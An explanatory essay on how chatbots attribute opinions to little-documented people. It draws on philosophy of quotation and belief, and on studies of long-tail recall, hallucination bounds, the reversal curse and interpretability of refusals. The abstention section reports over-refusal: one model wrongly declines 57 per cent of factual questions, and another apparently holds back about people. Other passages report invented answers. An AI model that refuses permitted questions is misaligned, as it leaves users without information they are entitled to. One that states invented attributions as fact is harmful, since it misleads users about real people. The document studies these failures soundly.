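# How AI models answer questions about what a little-known person believes or has said

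## The question and what an answer can claim

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about other people's opinions, for example what a councillor thinks of a planned bypass or whether a researcher still defends her old method. An answer to such a question is an attribution, a statement that a named person said something, or holds or would hold a view. Presidents and film stars have extensive public records, but most people are little-documented, meaning that few public texts about them exist or few of those texts record their views. A chatbot can still write a fluent answer about such a person, but the view it gives may just be typical of the person's profession or party. Attribution fidelity is the degree to which the views and words a model attributes to a person match the record in content, strength, date and wording.

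The example used throughout is Berit Halloway, an invented soil scientist with three papers on measuring carbon in ploughed fields. She has given one interview, to a local newspaper in 2019, which printed two sentences of hers: "Farmers shouldn't be selling carbon credits. Nobody can measure what the soil is holding." A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air or removed from it, and farmers can earn credits by managing land so that the soil stores more carbon. A man deciding whether to enrol his farm in a credit scheme asks a chatbot what Halloway thinks of carbon markets. Then, out of curiosity, he asks what she thinks of nuclear power, which she has never discussed in public.

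The first question already covers more than Halloway's recorded remarks. Carbon markets include schemes in which operators of power stations and steelworks trade permits to emit, but Halloway spoke only about fields.

### Four kinds of claim

The chatbot's reply could contain any of these sentences, which look much alike on a screen:

- Direct quotation: Halloway said, "Farmers shouldn't be selling carbon credits."
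- Report of what she said: Halloway said that farmers should not sell carbon credits.
- Belief inferred from conduct: Halloway thinks that farmland credits are a mistake.
- Prediction: Halloway would say that nuclear power is worth the cost.

The quotation is true only if Halloway used those exact words; getting her meaning right is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* entry gives the standard example that "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" does not, although the two mean the same. "Growers ought not to trade in carbon certificates" expresses much the same thought as Halloway's sentence, but it is false as a quotation. The evidence must also contain her exact words, either in a recording or in a text. For Halloway, that evidence is the newspaper page, which is based on a reporter's notes, and the reporter may have tidied her grammar in them.

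Journalists often quote only a phrase, as in *Halloway said that farmers "shouldn't be selling" credits*. Philosophers call this mixed quotation. The sentence makes one claim about what Halloway meant and another about the exact words she used, and either claim can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, spoken language has no obvious counterpart to quotation marks. Someone listening to a voice assistant may therefore be unable to tell Halloway's words from the assistant's paraphrase.

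A report without quotation marks is a claim about what Halloway said, but not about her exact words. It is true if what she said amounts to the same thing. The evidence is the same newspaper page, plus a fair reading of it. Reports usually go wrong by misreading the page. For example, "Halloway condemned carbon markets" changes both the strength and the scope of her statement.

A paraphrase can also mislead by describing the right thing in terms the person did not have in mind. Suppose Halloway has praised a county programme, Living Soils, without knowing that it pays farmers by selling carbon credits. Reporting that she favours the county's carbon credit programme would refer to the same programme but give readers the wrong idea of her views. This is a version of a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*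 entry uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is, though they are the same man. Philosophers disagree about how to solve the puzzle. Saul Kripke, for one, thought the problem lay in the practice of reporting beliefs itself. On any of these theories, though, a paraphrase can lose information by changing the description under which a person accepted something.

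An inferred belief is true only if it matches Halloway's state of mind, which no document contains. A principle that Kripke named Disquotation connects a person's words to their beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a person who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes, at that time, what the sentence expresses. For the principle to apply, Halloway must mean what she says, have thought about it, and understand the words. A soil scientist talking to a newspaper about soil carbon plausibly meets all three conditions, so the interview supports both the report of what she said and the inference that she believed it, at least in 2019.

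A person's other conduct is also evidence of what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) entry describes a family of theories on which believing something means being disposed to act, speak and feel surprise as though it were true. On a rival view, it means having a representation of it stored in the mind, ready for use in reasoning. On both views, actions are good evidence of belief, though a later fact can overturn that evidence. But the same belief leads different people to act differently. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. If Halloway turned down work for a credit broker, she may have objected to credits, or the fee may have been too low. A belief may also never show in a person's conduct. The entry's examples are a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges wrong, and an American who never travels and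 believes that there is at least one church in Nice. Halloway's opinion of nuclear power, if she has one, probably makes no difference to anything she does at work.

We can't infer Halloway's beliefs about nuclear power from her silence either. A companion principle, Converse Disquotation, lets us infer that someone doesn't believe a sentence if she withholds acceptance of it. But to withhold acceptance, she must consider the sentence and decline to assent, and nobody has put a sentence about nuclear power to Halloway.

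The prediction concerns a situation that has not occurred. It is true if Halloway would give that answer when asked, but it has no definite truth value until someone specifies the setting, such as an interview with a reporter, lunch with a colleague or an anonymous survey. A correct prediction of someone's answer need not match a belief the person already holds. The Muscovite would have told an official that the purges were just without believing it, and Halloway may have no view of nuclear power now but form one on being asked. Most everyday predictions still rely on judging what someone believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to someone and then expecting her to act rationally on them.

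Predicting Halloway's answer in this way would require her recorded views on related matters, such as energy prices, radioactive waste or the reliability of engineers' estimates, and there are none. The only evidence left is what other soil scientists think. Suppose seven in ten of them favour nuclear power. Then "she would probably favour it" is a reasonable bet, but it would be equally reasonable for any soil scientist, because it uses nothing about Halloway except her profession. "She does favour it" would be a claim about her own view, with no evidence about her to support it.

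### Hard cases

Real records seldom consist of a clear statement to a newspaper. Suppose that Halloway is the third of five authors on a paper that ends by calling soil credits workable under strict sampling. That sentence was published under her name, but she may not have written it. In a study in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts* (2001), Christine Laine and colleagues examined contribution statements for 206 articles in two medical journals. They found that 95 per cent of first authors reported helping to draft the paper, compared with 51 per cent of second authors and 27 per cent of third authors.

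Being listed as an author also doesn't mean that a person agrees with everything in a paper. In *The hidden research paper*, Horton asked the 54 people listed on ten articles in *The Lancet* six questions about their own study. Thirty-six replied. They often admitted important weaknesses that the article did not mention, and they frequently disagreed with one another about what the findings meant and what research should come next. Little of this had been published. Ten articles picked from one journal can't show how common such disagreement is, but Graham Mowatt and Jeremy Grimshaw, at the same Peer Review Congress, gave a figure for Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. In 31 of 362 reviews, about 9 per cent, the main contact thought that not every author would feel comfortable explaining the major conclusions in a talk. The figure is rough because the contacts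 were answering for their colleagues.

Even a paper with one author is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists may properly publish conclusions they do not believe, because a field makes progress when its members propose rival hypotheses and let others test them. Their example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who from 1907 to 1912 defended in print the theory that X-rays and gamma rays are pairs of charged particles bound together. In a private letter of 1910 he called it "the best model to be devised at present" and said he had no right to say more. Dang and Bright conclude that he did not believe it. But someone who half believed the theory might as easily have written that letter, and it would be inaccurate to say either that he believed it or that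 he did not.

Dang and Bright make a distinction that is more useful for Halloway's case. They accept a stricter standard for testimony to the public or to policy-makers than for conclusions addressed to other specialists. If they are right, her one interview in a local newspaper is better evidence of what she believes than all three of her papers.

A person can sign an open letter without wanting what it calls for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked 37 early signatories why they had signed. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, the two researchers wrote that many neither expected a pause nor advocated one, although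 all thought the pace of development inappropriate and potentially very dangerous. They had signed to alert developers, regulators or the public. The statement "she wants a pause" would therefore be false of many of these signatories, even though they all signed a letter calling for one. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) open with a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

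There can be the same gap between a text and its headline. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A reader who saw only the words "slowdown plan" could easily think they wanted a pause.

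Struckman and Kupiec let their interviewees read and approve what the paper attributed to them, a check that few attributions get. They also added a disclaimer that the paper does not necessarily reflect their own views. Anyone who used it as evidence of what Struckman herself thinks about AI would make the mistake it documents in others.

A citation in a document is weaker evidence than a signature that a person agrees with it. After several researchers objected that the 2023 letter had cited their work, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute explained, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that citing someone meant claiming their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. Dan Hendrycks, whom the letter also cited, stood by its contents, so readers could not have told from the citations alone which of these researchers agreed with the letter.

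Reposts on social media fall between quoting and agreeing. If Halloway reposts a farming union's attack on carbon brokers without comment, most readers will assume that she agrees with it. Marsili, in *Retweeting*, accepts that this is the default reading but argues that a repost is still a form of quotation, one that points to someone's words instead of reproducing them. His test is whether the poster can cancel the impression of agreement. Someone can coherently say of a repost, "I only wanted people to see it", but not "I agree that peas are legumes, but I didn't mean that I believe it." Politicians exploit this freedom to disown posts whose purpose was obvious, so a denial does not settle whether the poster agreed. A single repost therefore establishes only that Halloway passed the message on. Twenty reposts, all hostile to brokers, would be decent evidence of her own opinion, though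 the words would still be other people's.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, found that readers tend to take an essay as evidence of its writer's beliefs even when they know the writer was assigned a side, as debaters are. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought, on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). When the writer had apparently chosen a side freely, the students' average estimate was 59.62 for a favourable essay and 17.38 for a hostile one. When an exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.10 and 22.87. Knowing about the assignment cut the gap from about 42 points to 21, but an assigned essay should reveal almost nothing about its writer's views. Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had overlooked the instructions, and they ran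 a second experiment framed as a college debate. They list the tendency among the findings for the whole series. If reporters and bloggers read as these students did, they could report a debating speech by Halloway as her own belief, and a chatbot could then repeat the error.

The theory behind the experiment also holds that a statement reveals most about a speaker when she made it freely and few people in her position would have made it. By that standard, if a soil scientist tells a farming district, unprompted, that its farmers should forgo a source of income, her statement is good evidence of what she believes. The theory gives no such support to the assumption that she shares her profession's usual opinion of nuclear power, because that assumption isn't based on anything she said.

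The four claims differ most clearly when a person has abandoned a statement. Suppose Halloway told a growers' meeting in 2024 that better soil sensors had changed her mind, and nobody wrote it down. The 2019 quotation and the report remain true if each keeps its date, but "Halloway opposes farmland credits" was false by then. Disquotation ties belief to a time because the person can change her mind afterwards. Anyone who uses an old document to say what a person believes now is assuming that nothing has changed since. How safe that assumption is depends on the person's reasons. Halloway's objection rested on the state of measurement, which improves, so the assumption is less safe for her than it would be for someone who objected on principle.

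### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes all the text so far, including the user's question and its own partial reply, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it to predict very large amounts of text and then adjusted to make its answers more useful. There is always a most probable next token after "Halloway argues that", and no separate step checks whether a record of Halloway's argument exists.

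Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without searching or being given a text. Retrieval means fetching documents such as the interview, for example by web search, and adding them to the text from which the model generates its answer. Without search, a model may have no usable information about Halloway. With search, it may still misread the interview or find a different Berit Halloway.

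The resulting inventions are usually called hallucinations, a term researchers define in more than one way. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a model's output an extrinsic hallucination when it is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one when it is inconsistent with text supplied in the conversation. By their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. For attributions, the natural standard is the record of what the person said and did. By that standard, a hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that neither the record nor the supplied text supports, even if it is true. If a chatbot states without such support that Halloway favours nuclear power, it has hallucinated even if she does, because it was right only by luck.

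The alternative is abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. A model can abstain on part of a question, for example by answering about farmland credits and declining on nuclear power. It can also abstain too often. Bang and colleagues asked models about facts in Wikipedia and about things that do not exist, such as a made-up brand of printer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly refused 4 per cent of the factual questions and treated 42 per cent of the invented things as real. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrongly refused 57 per cent of the factual questions and treated 7 per cent of the invented things as real. Both models date from 2024 and serve here only to illustrate the trade-off between the two errors.

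### Obscure people and unrecorded views

The two questions about Halloway call for different degrees of abstention. Her view of farmland credits is in a newspaper archive, so a chatbot that cannot state her view lacks access to a fact that someone else could look up. Her view of nuclear power cannot be looked up because no archive contains it.

A well-known person can be in the second position without being in the first. Imagine a novelist who has given fifty interviews and never mentioned nuclear power. A model can correctly state a great deal about her from parametric knowledge, and a search returns thousands of pages, but on this subject she is as little-documented as Halloway. The danger is different because a model can place a guess about the novelist among true details about her books and politics, which makes the guess look researched. For Halloway, it has almost nothing except her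 job title to support a guess.

Silence about nuclear power is also weaker evidence in Halloway's case than in the novelist's. Fifty interviewers could have asked the novelist about it, and the fact that it never came up is slight evidence that she has no strong public position on it. Halloway has had only one interviewer, who came to ask about soil and had little reason to raise nuclear power.

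## Why models learn little about people who are rarely written about

A model may have been trained on the newspaper page with Halloway's remark about carbon credits and still be unable to state her view. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights a little for each token of text. A sentence that appears on thousands of pages moves the weights in the same direction thousands of times, whereas Halloway's sentence moves them once, and the adjustments for other text can cancel that effect.

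Halloway belongs to the long tail, the many people and facts that each appear rarely in training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, traces models' poor knowledge of the long tail partly to the goal of training. Predicting frequent tokens well reduces a model's total error most, so rare facts have little influence on the weights.

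### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how repetition in the training data affects what a model learns. For each quiz question, they used a program that recognises the names of people and places to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both names, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did.

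The count is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer its question.

Human annotators, who could see the relevant background text, did best on the questions about rare facts, while models did worst on them. This suggests that the models' poor results aren't simply due to those questions being harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is the best evidence that models recall facts because of the documents themselves, rather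 than some other feature of famous subjects.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from a public database of facts, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views, which are much easier to collect than document counts. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15 per cent, one with 20 billion scored 16 per cent, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent.

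Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily but very slowly with model size. They extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> weights, several million times its actual number, to match people who had the background text in front of them. The exact figure is unreliable because it lies far beyond the size of any model they tested.

### Does the pattern hold in current models?

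Those models are now out of date, but the pattern has persisted. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some questions were about 345 computer scientists. Li asked for each person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, and told the models to say if they did not know the person. An answer earned full marks only if it gave the right subfield and a detail that Li could check. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 7 per cent for researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59 per cent for those with 10,000 or more. These averages include small models, so the best models do better.

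Citations and a related index of output together explain only about 35 per cent of the variation. Researchers who are associated with a very popular software tool, or who have their own Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86 per cent regardless of how often they were cited. Li suggests that recall depends on how many documents state the fact together with the person's name. Tutorials and course notes repeat the name of a tool's inventor in a way that citations in specialist papers do not. But Li did not count those documents, so the explanation rests on indirect measures.

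Larger models still recall more. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. But among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones recalled hardly more than older ones of the same size, although reasoning improved greatly over that period. A model can work out a sum by reasoning, but it can recall the year a particular museum opened only if that year is stored in its weights.

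A model can score low on a subject even when it has the information. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject and checked the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. Of ten kinds of subject, all three models tested did worst on people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Its lists covered only 13.5 per cent of the reference facts, but the sources supported 81.6 per cent of what it stated. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that later training had taught the model to hold back about people. Li also warns that refusals make cautious models look more ignorant than they are. But all 100 people had Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters. Halloway has no article, so holding back is unlikely to be the main reason for a blank answer about her.

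### Facts with no pattern to learn

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports tests from May 2025 in which chatbots were asked about the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three chatbots were also asked for the title of his dissertation, and each invented a different one. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001. GPT-4o named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, while the other two named Harvard and MIT. All three invented titles would suit a researcher in Kalai's field, and a model can get that much right from general patterns.

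OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, illustrates the problem with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out a pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from this. They first show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a checker that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability and rejects it otherwise. They prove that, as long as the base model's probabilities fit the training text, the base model produces errors at a rate at least roughly twice the checker's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random errors. No checker can do well on the birthday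 of someone who never appeared in the training text.

Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how often such people will come up. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a tiny training set has ten birthday statements, of which five are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two retired bus drivers. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so by Turing's method about 20 per cent of further birthday statements will concern people who are not in the set.

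Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It is a share of statements, not of people: in the tiny set, half of the four people appear once, but the singleton rate is 20 per cent. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, a base model's error rate on such facts is no lower than

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the frequencies in the training text.

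If 2 million of 10 million birthday statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, *s* is 0.20. The second term is about 0.005, because each question has 364 wrong answers, and the third is about 0.042. The model must therefore get at least 15 per cent of birthday questions wrong, less *δ*. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum rises to 19 per cent. With only 10,000, the third term is 0.90, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

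A model that had memorised every birthday in the training text would still come close to this limit. For the 20 per cent of questions about people absent from the text, it would have to guess, and would be right once in 365 tries, so its overall error rate would be about 19.9 per cent.

So the formula uses facts that appear only once mainly to estimate how much is missing from the training text. The theorem does not imply that a model must get those facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version of the theorem, adds that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once. Yet BLOOM missed three-quarters of the questions for which about ten documents existed. Real models also fail to retain much of their training text, so their error rates can be well above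 the theorem's minimum.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every training statement is true.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Questions come up as often in use as they did in training.
- Each correct answer is a random draw, independent of all the others.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when any of the first three assumptions fails, as all three do in practice. The assumption that answers are random is the one that matters for opinions.

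The *δ* term limits the result to base models. Pretraining keeps *δ* small because it rewards probabilities that match the text. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large. Further training can make a chatbot say "I don't know" more often, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving that answer no credit.

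*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations that tested the earlier version of the bound. Hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once. When Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples, the hallucination rate halved in some cases but the model's probabilities fitted the data less well, a trade-off that the bound predicts.

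### From birthdays to opinions

The formula gives no useful minimum error rate for the question of whether Halloway favours nuclear power. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/*E* equals 2 and the minimum falls below zero. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the formula can give a positive minimum only if a question has more than ten wrong answers. Another theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers questions with as few as two options, but it requires exactly one correct answer and doesn't allow "I don't know". If Halloway has no view on nuclear power, neither option is correct and that theorem doesn't apply.

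Opinions are also easier to guess than birthdays. If seven in ten soil scientists favour nuclear power, a model that attributes this view to all of them will be right 70 per cent of the time, whereas a guess at someone's birthday will be right about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Mallen and colleagues found a similar effect with facts. On questions about which country something belongs to, accuracy was high and had no clear relation to popularity. They attributed this to clues in the question, such as a name that sounds Polish or Japanese. A correct answer about an obscure person is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about that person, and it is even weaker evidence when the question is about a yes-or-no opinion.

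The details of an opinion are much harder to guess. Halloway gave a particular reason for opposing farmland credits, in a particular year and in particular words. If 70 per cent of soil scientists shared her position, divided equally among four reasons, and the statement was equally likely to come from any of ten years, all independently, a guess at the position would be right 70 per cent of the time. A guess at the position and the reason would be right 17.5 per cent of the time, and a guess that included the year 1.75 per cent. Her exact words are practically impossible to guess. The more specific an attribution is, the more it resembles a birthday, and the better Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to it.

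Li's results on dates support the same conclusion. Between 37 and 47 per cent of answers about founding years were wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about capitals. Any plausible four-digit number fits in a sentence about when a museum opened.

### The reversal curse

A model that can name the author of a sentence may be unable to produce the sentence when given the author's name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." After training on facts in this order, the largest version gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the training facts put the name first, it was right 50 per cent of the time in the trained order and never in reverse.

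This happens because models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes his name more probable after the title of his work, but does little to make the title more probable after his name, because the title never follows the name in that sentence. Using a larger model did not help, and neither did adding 30 paraphrases of each fact, since they all kept the same order.

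Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. They asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. But base models from Meta's Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

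Newspapers often print the words first and the speaker second, as in "Farmers shouldn't be selling carbon credits," said Berit Halloway. A model trained on that line might complete it with her name. But the farmer has her name and is asking for her words. Berglund and colleagues did not test quotations, but their results suggest that the model may fail in this direction. That would put Halloway at a particular disadvantage, because her interview may be the only text that contains her remark, and it gives the words and the name in only one order. Coverage of a president includes many examples of both orders.

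The effect depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective, and found that GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on such tasks. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts remain rare however much text a developer collects. These experiments are two or three years old, and the effect may be weaker in current chatbots. Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could reverse a fact if the prompt contained it.

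### Recorded jobs and unrecorded views

A model may correctly state where Halloway works but have no information about what she thinks. Her employer's name appears beside hers on each of her papers, on the university's staff page and in conference programmes, while her opinion of farmland credits appears in one newspaper.

More pages about a little-known person's employer would not help a model learn her opinion. Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mentioned the subject of a question, such as Dante, whether or not they also mentioned the answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and answer together, the number that mentioned the subject had no relation to accuracy. A subject's fame therefore does not help a model recall a fact that few documents state.

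Li found the same thing with institutions and landmarks. Among those with Wikipedia pages in 16 or more languages, models recalled names 73 per cent of the time and years of founding or opening 47 per cent of the time. Among those with pages in five languages or fewer, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. The gap was much larger for names than for years. A famous bridge is named in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. Models did better than expected on the founding years of journals, which Li attributes to the dates and titles in bibliographies. They did worse on the founding years of towns, which usually appear in a single section of a Wikipedia page.

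These studies tested facts rather than opinions, and opinions are probably more like the founding years of towns. Journals require authors to state where they work, and universities publish staff lists, but nobody requires a soil scientist to publish her views on carbon markets.

Local officials are in much the same position. A council's website repeats a councillor's party and ward on many pages, but his opinion of a bypass may be in the minutes of one meeting. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on questions to which sources report more than one answer. The models gave every answer for 38.7 per cent of questions about people, organisations and events, but for only 12.0 per cent of those about government and civic affairs. A possible reason is that developers often repeat Wikipedia in their training data, which favours prominent people over details such as vote counts. The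 models did give part of the answer to more than half of the civic questions.

Document counts probably overstate what a model could learn about someone's views. All three of Halloway's papers concern carbon in soil, and some may mention credits as the reason for measuring it. A program that counted documents containing both "Halloway" and "carbon credits" would include any that do, even though none of them contain her opinion on whether farmers should sell credits.

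## How a model recognises a name, and what happens when it only half does

A model with no usable information about Halloway can still answer well by saying that it does not know her views. To do that reliably, its internal calculations must differ between names it has learned about and names it has not. Interpretability researchers, who study those calculations, have found a signal that differs in this way. In this section, a model "recognises" a name if the name sets off that signal, even if the model has not learned the particular thing a user asks about.

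### Directions for known and unknown names

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes at once. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these lists in a more readable form. The autoencoder has a large dictionary of fixed patterns of numbers, called directions, and must rebuild each list by adding together only a few of them. Researchers then look at which texts activate each direction.

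*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and had the models complete facts about each. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

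Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best directions made this distinction for all four kinds of subject. In the smaller model, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name direction, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name direction. Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

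They then changed the directions while the chat version of Gemma answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-name direction to the smaller model's internal state made it decline almost every question. Editing the weights so the model could no longer produce that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss before.

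The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama. The added patterns were also about twice as large as the internal state. Adding patterns that large shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that it normally does. The edit to the weights is better evidence of the direction's normal role because it only removes something.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, but the directions still controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, and later training seems to teach the model to decline in response to it.

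The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. To complete a fact, a model uses components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, such as a person's name, to the position where it computes the next token. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction, the heads that fetch facts drew less on the name, even for known names.

### Refusal as the default

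In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They mapped which internal features, their term for meaningful patterns like the directions above, influenced one another as the model answered. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name, and it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When they ran it as a plain text predictor, without the chat format, it completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

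A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names add to the effect. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, had made Gemma decline a question about a famous player in much the same way. The Anthropic team also had to use interventions much stronger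 than the features' natural activity, and concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

If the account is right, the model declines to answer by default unless it recognises the name, rather than declining because it searched for Halloway's opinion and found nothing. The default therefore protects her only while her name is unfamiliar to the model.

### When a name is half-familiar

The Anthropic researchers also asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

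Karpathy's name activated some of the known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without that suppression, it apparently recognised Karpathy well enough not to refuse, but could not recall a paper of his. It named a famous one instead, which fits a pattern in *Popular but Wrong* (2025), where 40 to 70 per cent of the wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer.

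The same could happen with opinions. A model may decline to state the views of someone it does not recognise, and it may correctly recall those of a president. Other people's names are familiar enough to stop the refusal, but the model has not learned their views. The novelist who gave fifty interviews without mentioning nuclear power is almost certainly in this group, and Halloway might be too if her three papers made her name familiar to the model.

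Partial knowledge is common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested the smaller Gemma 2 on football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of 3,669 subjects, about half, the model recalled at least one fact but failed to recall another. Ferrando and colleagues counted such a subject as known if the model got two or more facts right and discarded it if the model got only one, so they did not test half-familiar names as a separate group.

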